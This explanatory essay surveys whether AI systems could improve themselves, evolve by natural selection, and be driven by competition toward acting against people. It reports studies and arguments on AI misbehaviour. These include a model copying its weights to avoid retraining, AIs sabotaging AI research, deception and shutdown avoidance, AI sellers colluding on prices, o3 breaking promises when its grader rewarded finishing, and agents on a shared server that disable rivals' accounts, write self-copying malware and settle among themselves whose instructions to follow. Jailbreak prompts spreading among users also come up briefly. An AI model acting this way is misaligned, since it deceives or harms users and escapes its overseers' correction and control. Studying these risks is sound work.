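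That is a good reason to expect a large speed-up even if models never develop good judgement. But the acceleration can only sustain itself if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which growth can become explosive even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

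### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

An AI that could improve itself might choose not to. The usual view is that it probably would improve itself, because being smarter helps with almost any goal (If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objects that people fear AI systems that are more capable than them and have different goals, and that an AI would have the same reason to fear its successor.

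Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve this, because a system can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, apparently because it had come to value the keys themselves.

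In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting works better and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see this as wasting metal. Salib argues that the AI would run the same risk if it retrained itself, because the changed system would want to keep its new goals.

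Salib thinks that recognising this danger is easier than improving AI, which is easier than ensuring that a successor has the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Yet AI agents already work on their own successors, because developers train them to do it and people assign it to them. Salib excludes tools that have no awareness of their own goals, but lack of awareness can't fully explain why agents do this work, since he reports that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might fear a more capable one. A system can understand that argument without having any lasting goal that a successor would threaten. If training has mainly taught it to complete research tasks, building a better model is another such task.

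The argument is stronger for a system with lasting goals of its own. In tests, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights when it expected harmful retraining, which suggests that models can sometimes act to protect their goals. But refusing to build a successor might not protect those goals, since people could build one anyway and switch the old system off. An AI might do better by secretly shaping the successor's goals, a danger that Chan and colleagues also raise. Salib suggests that AIs could instead work together to stop people from improving AI, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. That might prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would mean that people had already lost control of their research systems.

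An AI could improve without creating new goals, by making exact copies of itself or running the same weights on faster hardware. Salib replies that copies might become rivals if each one's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, and that people would probably notice an AI building a chip factory. But if their goal is only that metal gets bent, no matter who bends it, the copies have no such reason to compete. An AI could also use better software to run the same weights more efficiently, which wouldn't require a factory.

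In the simplest version of the feedback model, improvement only increases A, which measures how many AI researchers the hardware can run, and doesn't make those researchers cleverer. Under Salib's argument, an AI has little reason to avoid this kind of improvement. But having more researchers may not achieve much by itself. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

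## Would AI systems evolve by natural selection?

AI systems already meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but people still decide which ones to copy. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how long people will keep making that decision and how much protection this gives.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection:

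- variation: its members differ from one another;
- inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents;
- differences in fitness: some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

Natural selection can occur without genes or living things. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that AI models already meet the conditions for it. Developers copy them, their weights and training data vary, and people are more likely to reuse the ones that perform well. The conditions apply separately to each part of a system that people or programs copy.

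| What gets copied | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | fine-tuning, merging, retraining | exact in a plain copy, partial after further training | 16 of one IBM model's 18 children had no children of their own |
| Prompts and notes | people and models rewrite them | exact, for anyone who copies the text | people reuse the ones that work |
| Whole agents | any part can change | only the parts that someone copies | operators mostly decide which agents to run |

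The third condition is the hardest to check, because a model can spread for reasons unrelated to the features it passes on. For example, people download some models because a famous company made them.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes today's large language models as a case of "persistence without descent". A company keeps retraining and updating one system, which accumulates improvements without having offspring. Other theorists think selection can act without reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* treats the number of offspring as only one measure of fitness, with survival as another. Rainey's description fits a chatbot that one company keeps updating, but not the models on Hugging Face, where models descend from other models and some lineages have died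 out.

It is also debatable whether selection by people counts as natural. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich treat it as a matter of degree. According to the abstract, which Quillette reprints, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent, far-sighted agents. This view is more useful than a yes or no, because the label matters less than whether the people selecting can see which features they are spreading.

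### How fast a better copier takes over

Suppose a population contains two variants, and one leaves more copies than the other. If x is the first variant's share of the population and s is its advantage per generation, then

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

where t is time in generations. The share grows slowly when the variant is rare, because there are few copies of it to multiply. It grows slowly again when the variant is nearly universal, because few rivals are left to replace.

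For a variant to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, its ratio to its rivals has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln(9,801)/s generations, or 9.19/s. With a 10% advantage (s = 0.1), the takeover takes about 92 generations. If a generation lasts three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, that is about nine months.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | At 3 days each | At 6 months each | At 27 years each |
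|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 919 | 7.5 years | 460 years | 25,000 years |
| 10% | 92 | 9 months | 46 years | 2,500 years |
| 50% | 18 | 8 weeks | 9 years | 500 years |

A company might release a new model roughly every six months, whereas a human generation is 27 years. Selection could be very fast among small programs that copy themselves, but among a company's successive models it would be so slow that deliberate redesign would matter far more.

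The equation leaves out the riskiest stage for a new variant, when only one copy of it exists. In a population of steady size, a copy with a 10% advantage leaves 1.1 copies on average, but it may well leave none. If the number varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution), the variant's line has about an 18% chance of escaping extinction. The equation also describes just one variant taking over the population, while a complex new ability usually needs many such takeovers, each starting with another useful change.

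### The evolvable AI paper

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends. They define evolvable AI in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They also argue that such systems could become dangerous well before they match human intelligence, once they are complex enough to evolve further complexity.

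Its breeder setting, in which people determine fitness, has been used in computing since the 1960s. Programmers write "genetic algorithms" that generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best, alter them and repeat. Developers now improve prompts and whole models in similar ways. The standard example of an ecosystem setting is Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody decides which of Tierra's programs are fittest, yet parasites evolve that exploit other programs, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra runs in a closed environment, but Müller and his co-authors think some current AI is moving towards the same conditions in open environments, citing agents that reward and deploy themselves.

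Their larger claim is that this could become a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry developed that idea with John Maynard Smith in a 1995 book about the few occasions when life changed how it stored information or formed a new kind of individual, such as the first cells with a nucleus or the first many-celled organisms. The paper describes similar trends in AI, such as teams of agents, which make it less clear what counts as a single AI. Open Forum finds this interesting but unconvincing, since ordinary evolution also produces such changes on a smaller scale, and there have been only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years. The warning about uncontrolled evolution doesn't depend on this claim, because evolution can do great harm without a major transition, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and kill many people.

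### Boudry's reply and the answer to it

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents but argues that people still control how today's AI evolves. The evolvable AI paper treats the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own harness, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring, so people are still breeding them. Boudry's reply in PNAS condenses a longer essay.

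Open-weight models, which thousands of unconnected people copy and modify, are the harder case. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from countless uncoordinated choices, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

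He is right that uncoordinated human choice is still human choice. But Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by control over reproduction, and by that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Open-weight models fall in between in a different way, because a person decides to make each copy but no one has the power to stop the copying altogether.

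Replying to Boudry in July 2026, Müller and colleagues argued that recent replication experiments, including those by Pan, Air and their colleagues, open a path to the ecosystem setting even though the ability to replicate did not evolve. The experiments show that AI systems can replicate, but not that they meet the other requirements for natural selection, because each Qwen model in Air and colleagues' chain was an exact copy of the last.

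The two sides also argued about a comparison with COVID-19. The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone selection for spreading between hosts over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. The authors replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known beforehand and that stricter rules could have constrained them. This does not answer Boudry's objection. A virus with that history starts out very good at spreading, while an escaped AI would have to rely on abilities it had acquired in training for other purposes.

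Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has no stake in whether it deceives people, since the outcome doesn't affect its future propagation. That is mostly true of a single conversation. Over many conversations, though, companies train on user feedback and keep the models that customers like, so behaviour that wins people over can become more common in later versions. How a model behaves therefore does affect what gets copied, though whether this would favour harmful behaviour is a separate question.

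The two sides disagree less about timing than they appear to. Boudry thinks AI systems will probably reproduce in the wild at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them, and neither side has a way to estimate when.

### When does breeding become an ecosystem?

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the two settings are of little use to regulators unless someone can measure when a system moves from one to the other. They want assessors to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and to examine five properties. The table applies these properties to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the chain of Qwen copies that Air and colleagues made across four countries, and an ordinary company chatbot.

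| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Chain of Qwen copies | Company chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | yes, within the experiment | yes | no, the company starts them |
| Passes changes on to later copies | yes, in its code | there were no changes to pass on | only when the company trains a new version |
| Produces variants | yes | no | the company's staff do |
| Faces selection | yes, by coding tests that people chose | hardly any in three copies | yes, by company tests and customers |
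| Can act on its surroundings | runs commands and edits files | breaks into prepared machines | uses whatever tools people connect |

Each of the three systems needs people to supply at least one of the five properties. But they lack different properties, so engineers could combine existing parts into a system that has all five. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run and can also update its model. It already produces and keeps changes. If it could also start copies of itself on other machines, and each copy kept its own changes, the copies would form a lineage.

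The five properties are still a checklist, though a system can have each of them to a greater or lesser extent. The test would be more precise if it measured the average number of working copies that each copy makes and how much of the difference in copying success passes from parent to offspring. If none of that difference is inherited, the population can grow but selection can't change it.

### Could an AI switch evolution off?

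Organisms can't copy their genes perfectly, but computers can copy files with a negligible chance of error. Before sending a file, a program calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. The receiving machine repeats the calculation and requests the file again if the numbers differ. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing. Even if a billion damaged copies arrived every second for a billion years, the chance of any passing would be less than one in 10⁵⁰.

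An AI system trying to keep all its copies identical could therefore rule out random mutation. It could also rule out deliberate changes by having each copy regularly compare its weights, harness and notes with a master version and restore anything that differed. Without differences between copies, natural selection would not occur within that population.

However, the copies would be unable to learn anything lasting, because a copy that found a better way to do its job would lose that improvement at the next comparison. If the system allows learning, retraining or redesign, it also allows inherited differences. It might try to protect only its goals and let its skills change, but a checksum verifies numbers, and nobody can yet identify which of a model's numbers make up its goals.

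Freezing one population of AI systems would not stop evolution among others. If a frozen system competed with systems that learned, its inability to adapt would itself be an inherited difference, and probably a disadvantage in a changing environment. To stop evolution altogether, an AI would need enough power over its rivals to prevent them from changing or copying themselves.

Some writers on AI safety make the stronger claim that no control system can suppress selection forever. They argue that a learning system can't predict everything it will learn, so it can't check in advance for every change that might help some part of it to spread. Selection can act not only on whole systems but also on small parts, such as a scrap of code or a note. The controller also has to prevent unwanted copying every time, because a single failure is enough to let a part copy itself.

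Animal bodies are the best natural test of this, and they show that even a very good control system can fail. A body has to stop its own cells from competing to divide. It usually manages this for decades, but some cells escape control and become cancers. Most cancers die with their host. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes how a few have outlived their hosts by becoming independent lineages that spread from one animal to another, including tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish.

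This still doesn't establish that failure is certain, because the risk of failure could fall fast enough over time. A controller with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, the controller has about an 82% chance of never failing.

Selection can also increase the risk. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Resistance evolves only if some copies survive, so a controller that misses a few unauthorised copies each time makes its own job harder, while one that destroys them all does not. The argument is therefore convincing when a large population is already spreading, but much weaker when the controller stops copying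 before it starts.

### Learning from a predecessor's notes

The October 2026 experiments by Zhou and Freeman offer a small example of inherited change. Small models succeeded at installing another model 45% of the time without notes from earlier attempts, and between 61% and 84% of the time with them. The copies became better at a step they would need to reproduce, even though their weights stayed the same.

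An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 helps show whether this was evolution or learning. If z is a feature, such as the success rate, and w is the number of offspring, then the change in the average of z from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average. The first term is selection. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if members with a higher z leave more offspring. The second term is the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring.

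All members of the first generation had the same weights and no notes to inherit, so they had no inherited differences in skill, and the first term, which measures selection, was zero. The whole first improvement, at least 16 percentage points, therefore belongs to the second term, meaning that the models learned something and passed it on. Selection might have contributed later if better notes led to more copies, but the published figures are success rates and don't include numbers of descendants.

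The result shows how learning could create differences for natural selection to act on. For example, one lineage spreading in the wild might have notes that give it an 84% success rate, while another has no notes and succeeds 45% of the time. If both try equally often and copies rarely die, the first makes 1.87 times as many new copies per round. If each round of copies replaced the previous one, the first lineage would grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 15 generations, or six weeks at three days each. If its success rate were 61% instead, it would need about 30 generations.

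This works only if each lineage keeps its notes private. If all the copies could read the same notes, they would all get better at spreading, but none would gain an advantage over the others, so selection would have less effect.

### Prompts that people pass on

Selection may already be acting on text that people share, even if no AI system can copy itself. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users began posting prompts meant to make chatbots answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Others copy and modify the prompts that work, and people stop sharing a version once developers block it. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions, although most of the changes are deliberate, so the process resembles selective breeding by many people.

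Personas could spread in the same way. A persona is a character that a prompt leads a model to play. If one persona encourages its users to post its prompt elsewhere and another doesn't, the first will tend to become more common even if nobody designed it to.

*The sterile society* argues that such loops are already making online culture more uniform, because successful prompts and widely shared AI content become the input for the next round. It does not measure how any prompt spread. Popularity alone would not be enough evidence of natural selection, since people also share a prompt because a celebrity posted it. Researchers would need to know which version came from which, and whether the versions that spread further shared some feature that helped them. Laufer and colleagues could trace which models came from which because many people who upload a model state which one they started from.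 Prompts are harder to trace because people who paste one into a forum seldom say where they got it.

### People and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg have suggested that people and AI might come to evolve as a single unit. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of their article. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two ancient microbes joined so closely that they began to reproduce as one. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible human version, in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. The early signs it cites are AI's influence on who people meet and what jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

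According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, human–AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation as pairs for natural selection to act on them as units. Human reliance on AI would not be enough. Rainey argued in 2023 that a rule imposed from outside could create these conditions by making children inherit their parents' AI.

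He supported the idea with an experiment on bacteria. The researchers filled 60 small wells with an equal mix of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so each well looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. In a comparison group, they picked the 30 wells at random. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well in the comparison group, while the selected wells still held both strains. Selection between wells had overcome competition within them, although the strains had no way of cooperating. Rainey predicts that with more time the strains would evolve a way to cooperate, and would then stay together without the researchers' help.

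The experiment took 70 days, but human generations are much longer, so one kind of human–AI pair with a 10% advantage would need about 2,500 years to replace another. Few laws or customs last that long, and the AIs in these pairs would have changed beyond recognition by then.

A person and an AI that evolved as a unit would not necessarily form a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological groups evolve as units without having a mind of their own. He lists five levels of integration between people and AI, from using AI as a tool to sharing lasting memories and a common understanding of events with it, and classes the highest level as "not established".

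Hochberg considers such a merger "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organisation. Rainey, however, warns in a 2026 paper that people could end up in the position of the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them. Of the two microbes in the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

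The same paper describes a route through businesses, which would be faster because opening a branch takes less time than raising a child. Companies vary and compete, but they rarely produce new companies that resemble them, because much of how they work is in their employees' heads. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, its owners could copy the system into a new company and hire new people to work with it. Companies that were easy to copy would spread, and Rainey expects them to select and keep the people who follow the AI's procedures.

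## Would competition favour AI systems that act against people?

Competition favours harmful AI systems when the people choosing between systems can't see the harm or don't suffer from it. Otherwise, they usually choose something else. The dispute is only partly about evolution, because markets and training programs also affect which behaviour spreads.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, makes the best-known case for pessimism in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AI systems, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He therefore concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers might build altruistic agents,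 but he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

He explains how this could happen with a story about companies that give their AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits, such as not breaking the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agents only not to get caught. The two kinds of agent behave alike most of the time, but the less restricted agent does better in the occasional case where a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed.

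When months go by without anyone having to correct the AI agents, companies check them less. They also give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't, and armies face similar pressure from their rivals.

Hendrycks expects this competition to reward several traits. Autonomous agents are cheaper and faster because they don't wait for a person's approval. Deceptive agents can get credit for work they haven't done, or talk their overseers out of checking it. Agents that seek power gain resources that help with almost any goal, and agents that avoid being switched off can keep working. Such agents could make themselves hard to remove by becoming essential to power grids or financial systems. Once agents design their successors, people have little influence over the next generation.

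An agent with more options can always do what a restricted agent would have done, so it can't do worse if it chooses well and other people treat both agents the same way. But customers may treat them differently. If they know that an agent never lies, they can take its word without the proof they would need from an agent that lies whenever lying is profitable. A restriction can therefore win business, provided that customers can tell it is real. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing where outsiders can't tell what limits a company has set.

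### A broad meaning of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this or be conscious. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. Another is the lion that kills other males' cubs, which makes their mothers mate with him sooner.

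By the same definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument more briefly, and its examples include AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand.

The broad definition makes the argument easier to accept but less alarming. A tractor that sells well because it replaces farm workers would be selfish in much the same sense. To show that competition will produce dangerous agents, Hendrycks needs to show that deception and power-seeking in particular make agents more likely to be copied, not just that selection generally favours whatever gets copied. Whether they do depends on who is doing the copying and what they can observe.

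### Why animals cooperate, and whether AI would

Evolution has also produced much cooperation. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the mechanisms behind it might fail between AI systems and people. Biologists describe some of these mechanisms with simple formulas, which help show where they might fail.

Animals often help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours such help when

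r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Two exact copies of a model would have an r of 1, so selection could favour any help that benefits the recipient more than it costs the helper. An AI system and a person share no copied weights, so their r is about zero and no benefit is large enough. If AI systems spread by their own success, kinship would therefore encourage them to cooperate with their copies, not with us.

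Unrelated animals and people also trade favours. If w is the chance that two partners will meet again, helping is worthwhile when w × b > c, where c is what the helper gives up and b is now the value of the favour returned. If the helper gives up 1 and the returned favour is worth 3, helping is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting again is above one in three. If the partner can return only 0.8, helping is never worthwhile. Hendrycks worries that people will have less and less to offer as AI systems overtake them. At present, though, people provide chips, electricity and money, which are worth far more to an AI system than most of the favours it does in return.

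AI systems may also cooperate with each other at people's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight AI sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the sellers explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct way to communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. In a real market, customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

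Punishment deters cheating, even between strangers, if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. If a lie is worth $100 and one lie in 20 is discovered, the penalty has to be more than $2,000. Deterrence becomes harder as agents produce more work than people can read, because the chance of catching them falls. The penalty also has to affect what the agent does, but a fine usually falls on its owner, and switching off one copy doesn't stop a copy that someone else is running.

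### Two firms that would both rather be careful

Careful companies may feel forced to take risks even if their managers understand the danger. Suppose two firms use AI agents to serve the same customers, and each earns $10 million a year while it supervises its agents closely. If only one firm loosens its supervision, it works faster and takes $5 million of business from the other. If both loosen it, neither gains an advantage.

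Loose supervision also leads to accidents. Suppose each firm that loosens its supervision causes expected losses of $3 million a year to itself and $3 million a year to its rival, for example because customers stop trusting AI services in general. The table gives each firm's expected yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | B supervises closely | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A supervises closely** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 12 |
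| **A loosens** | A 12, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

A earns 12 instead of 10 by loosening supervision if B supervises closely, and 4 instead of 2 if B loosens too. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms loosen and each earns 4, although each would have earned 10 if both had supervised closely. These figures don't include the losses to the public.

The result depends on these amounts. Each firm loosens its supervision because the $5 million it gains, or avoids losing, is more than the $3 million of damage it does to itself. If it also had to compensate its rival for the other $3 million, loosening would cost it $6 million and neither firm would do it. The firms might also hold back if they expect to compete for years, because loosening first gains $2 million once but can cost $6 million in every later year. For this to work, each firm must be able to see how closely the other supervises its agents,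 which is hard from outside.

The example supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can erode safety, but it doesn't show what the AI systems themselves are like. Firms that loosen supervision will want agents that work well without it. A reliable agent meets that need, and so does one that hides its mistakes well. Hendrycks makes a similar distinction in his list of traits that might help an AI product spread, which includes both being useful to its user and only appearing useful.

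### Are buyers breeding AI like dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they deny that this makes selfishness likely. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, whereas people bred dogs for traits they liked. Developers and customers can likewise choose AI systems that are docile, obedient and unaggressive. As long as buyers decide which systems get copied, an AI system does better by pleasing them than by fighting for resources.

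This is also why they don't regard even ruthless market competition as Darwinian. Animals compete directly for food and mates, and no one plans the result, whereas AI products compete for the approval of people who can think ahead. A species that loses dies out, but a developer whose product fails can study what went wrong and design a better one.

One reply is that buyers don't always want what is good for everyone else. People have bred dogs to fight, and those dogs did what their owners wanted. An AI agent that breaks the law without getting its owner caught might be just as obedient. Hendrycks compares AI development to free markets in which successful companies pollute or treat their workers badly. Such competition can do harm whether or not it is called Darwinian.

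Another reply to Boudry and Friederich is that breeders select for traits they can see. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Those breeders could hear the laboured breathing, but an AI developer may not know that a system has learned to conceal its errors. The argument works well for traits that buyers can judge, but much less well for traits that only look good.

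### Cowen's missing model and LeCun's missing drive

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that Hendrycks has not given a formal model. The objection is fair, since words like "selfish" and "fit" can shift in meaning during a long argument. The two-firm example formally models one step, the erosion of supervision. The Price equation would be enough to model the evolutionary step. It shows that selection increases harm only if more harmful systems leave more copies. Whether they do depends on what buyers reward, which nobody has measured across AI products.

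Cowen also notes that people choose between systems in the early stages, so the first widely used ones should have traits that people like. Hendrycks accepts that people will have influence early on but expects them to lose it. How long good early choices last depends on how quickly systems replace one another. Among company models released every six months, a harmful trait with a 10% advantage would need nearly half a century to go from rare to almost universal, which gives people plenty of time to notice and correct the trend. Among programs that copy themselves every three days, it would need less than a year.

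Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that intelligence and the drive to survive are separate, and that humans have both because of evolution. An AI system could be extremely intelligent and have no drive to dominate anyone or even to stay switched on, unless its designers built one in.

LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't imply a drive to dominate, but Hendrycks thinks competition would create that drive, as it did in animals. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't help if AI systems are under similar selection. Hendrycks also points out that an agent has to keep running to finish its work, so it might resist being switched off in the middle of a job without caring about survival in general. LeCun's argument does undermine the common assumption that any sufficiently clever machine will want to take over, but it doesn't settle what training and markets reward.

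### Training is selection too

Developers select a model's behaviour during training, long before customers use it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored better more likely. Although the model has no offspring, behaviour that scores well becomes more common in its output, much as a fitter variant becomes more common in a population.

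*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how a company trained a language model, uses this similarity to predict which behaviours will spread. In each batch of training, a behaviour gets a push of

k × π × Ā

where k is a constant, π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, and Ā is how far those attempts score above the average. If the behaviour scores g better than the alternatives, Ā equals g × (1 − π), because the behaviour itself raises the average as it becomes common.

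The push is therefore about 25 times as strong for a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts as for one that appears in 1% of them. A behaviour that never appears gets no push, however well it would have scored. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares predictions of this kind with the results of 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but the predictions improved when they also included the grader's scores for that behaviour.

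Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this process can train a model to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever gets a high score, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents indicating that the grader valued finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the two copies showed how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

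The researchers did this with versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
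| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke its promise about as often without any of the documents, so reading them did not make it dishonest. But it was honest when the documents indicated that honesty would score well. This is a mixed result for anyone hoping to breed good behaviour, because the model responded strongly to what its grader appeared to reward. That is good if the grader rewards honesty and notices dishonesty, and bad otherwise.

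The researchers also tested whether the late version was just more easily influenced than the early one, using documents about harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. This suggests that the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular.

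It is less clear how widely the result applies. The o3 versions had no safety training, unlike the models people can use. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported trying the same method on Olmo 3 and not finding the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be correct. If so, the effect depends on something in the training, which developers may be able to change.

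One possible pressure is variety in training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader wants.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has 10,000 training attempts to allocate. If it divides them among ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each. If it divides them among 1,000 kinds, the model gets only ten attempts at each, but it can still practise guessing what the grader will reward on all 10,000. It can also practise other general habits throughout, such as checking its work or reading the instructions carefully. Varied training therefore favours general strategies,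 both harmful and harmless ones.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that spread because they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. It says it is "far from certain" that such motivations will arise. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable there, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey people. This could help a model with good motivations score about as well as one that seeks only a high score.

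Developers can also select directly for good behaviour, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. OpenAI rewarded a model for showing traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations built to test them. The model then did better on most of more than 50 other tests of good behaviour, which is encouraging because the improvement carried over to situations outside the training. However, a model that had only become better at predicting what graders like would also score well on such tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that this could make safety tests less informative as models get better at passing them.

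### Agents that fought over a server

Agents can also act against each other without being selected to do so. In August 2026, Anthropic described a test based on something it had seen in ordinary use. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours, and repeated the test 120 times with each of several models.

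All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. They disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Some of the malicious software they wrote could copy itself.

Some of the conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to decide. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But models in the Mythos class often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability did not always make the agents more peaceful.

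In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language worked best, and the losers accepted the result. One contestant had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Its rivals gave up the jobs their users had assigned them, so even in the peaceful solution, the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

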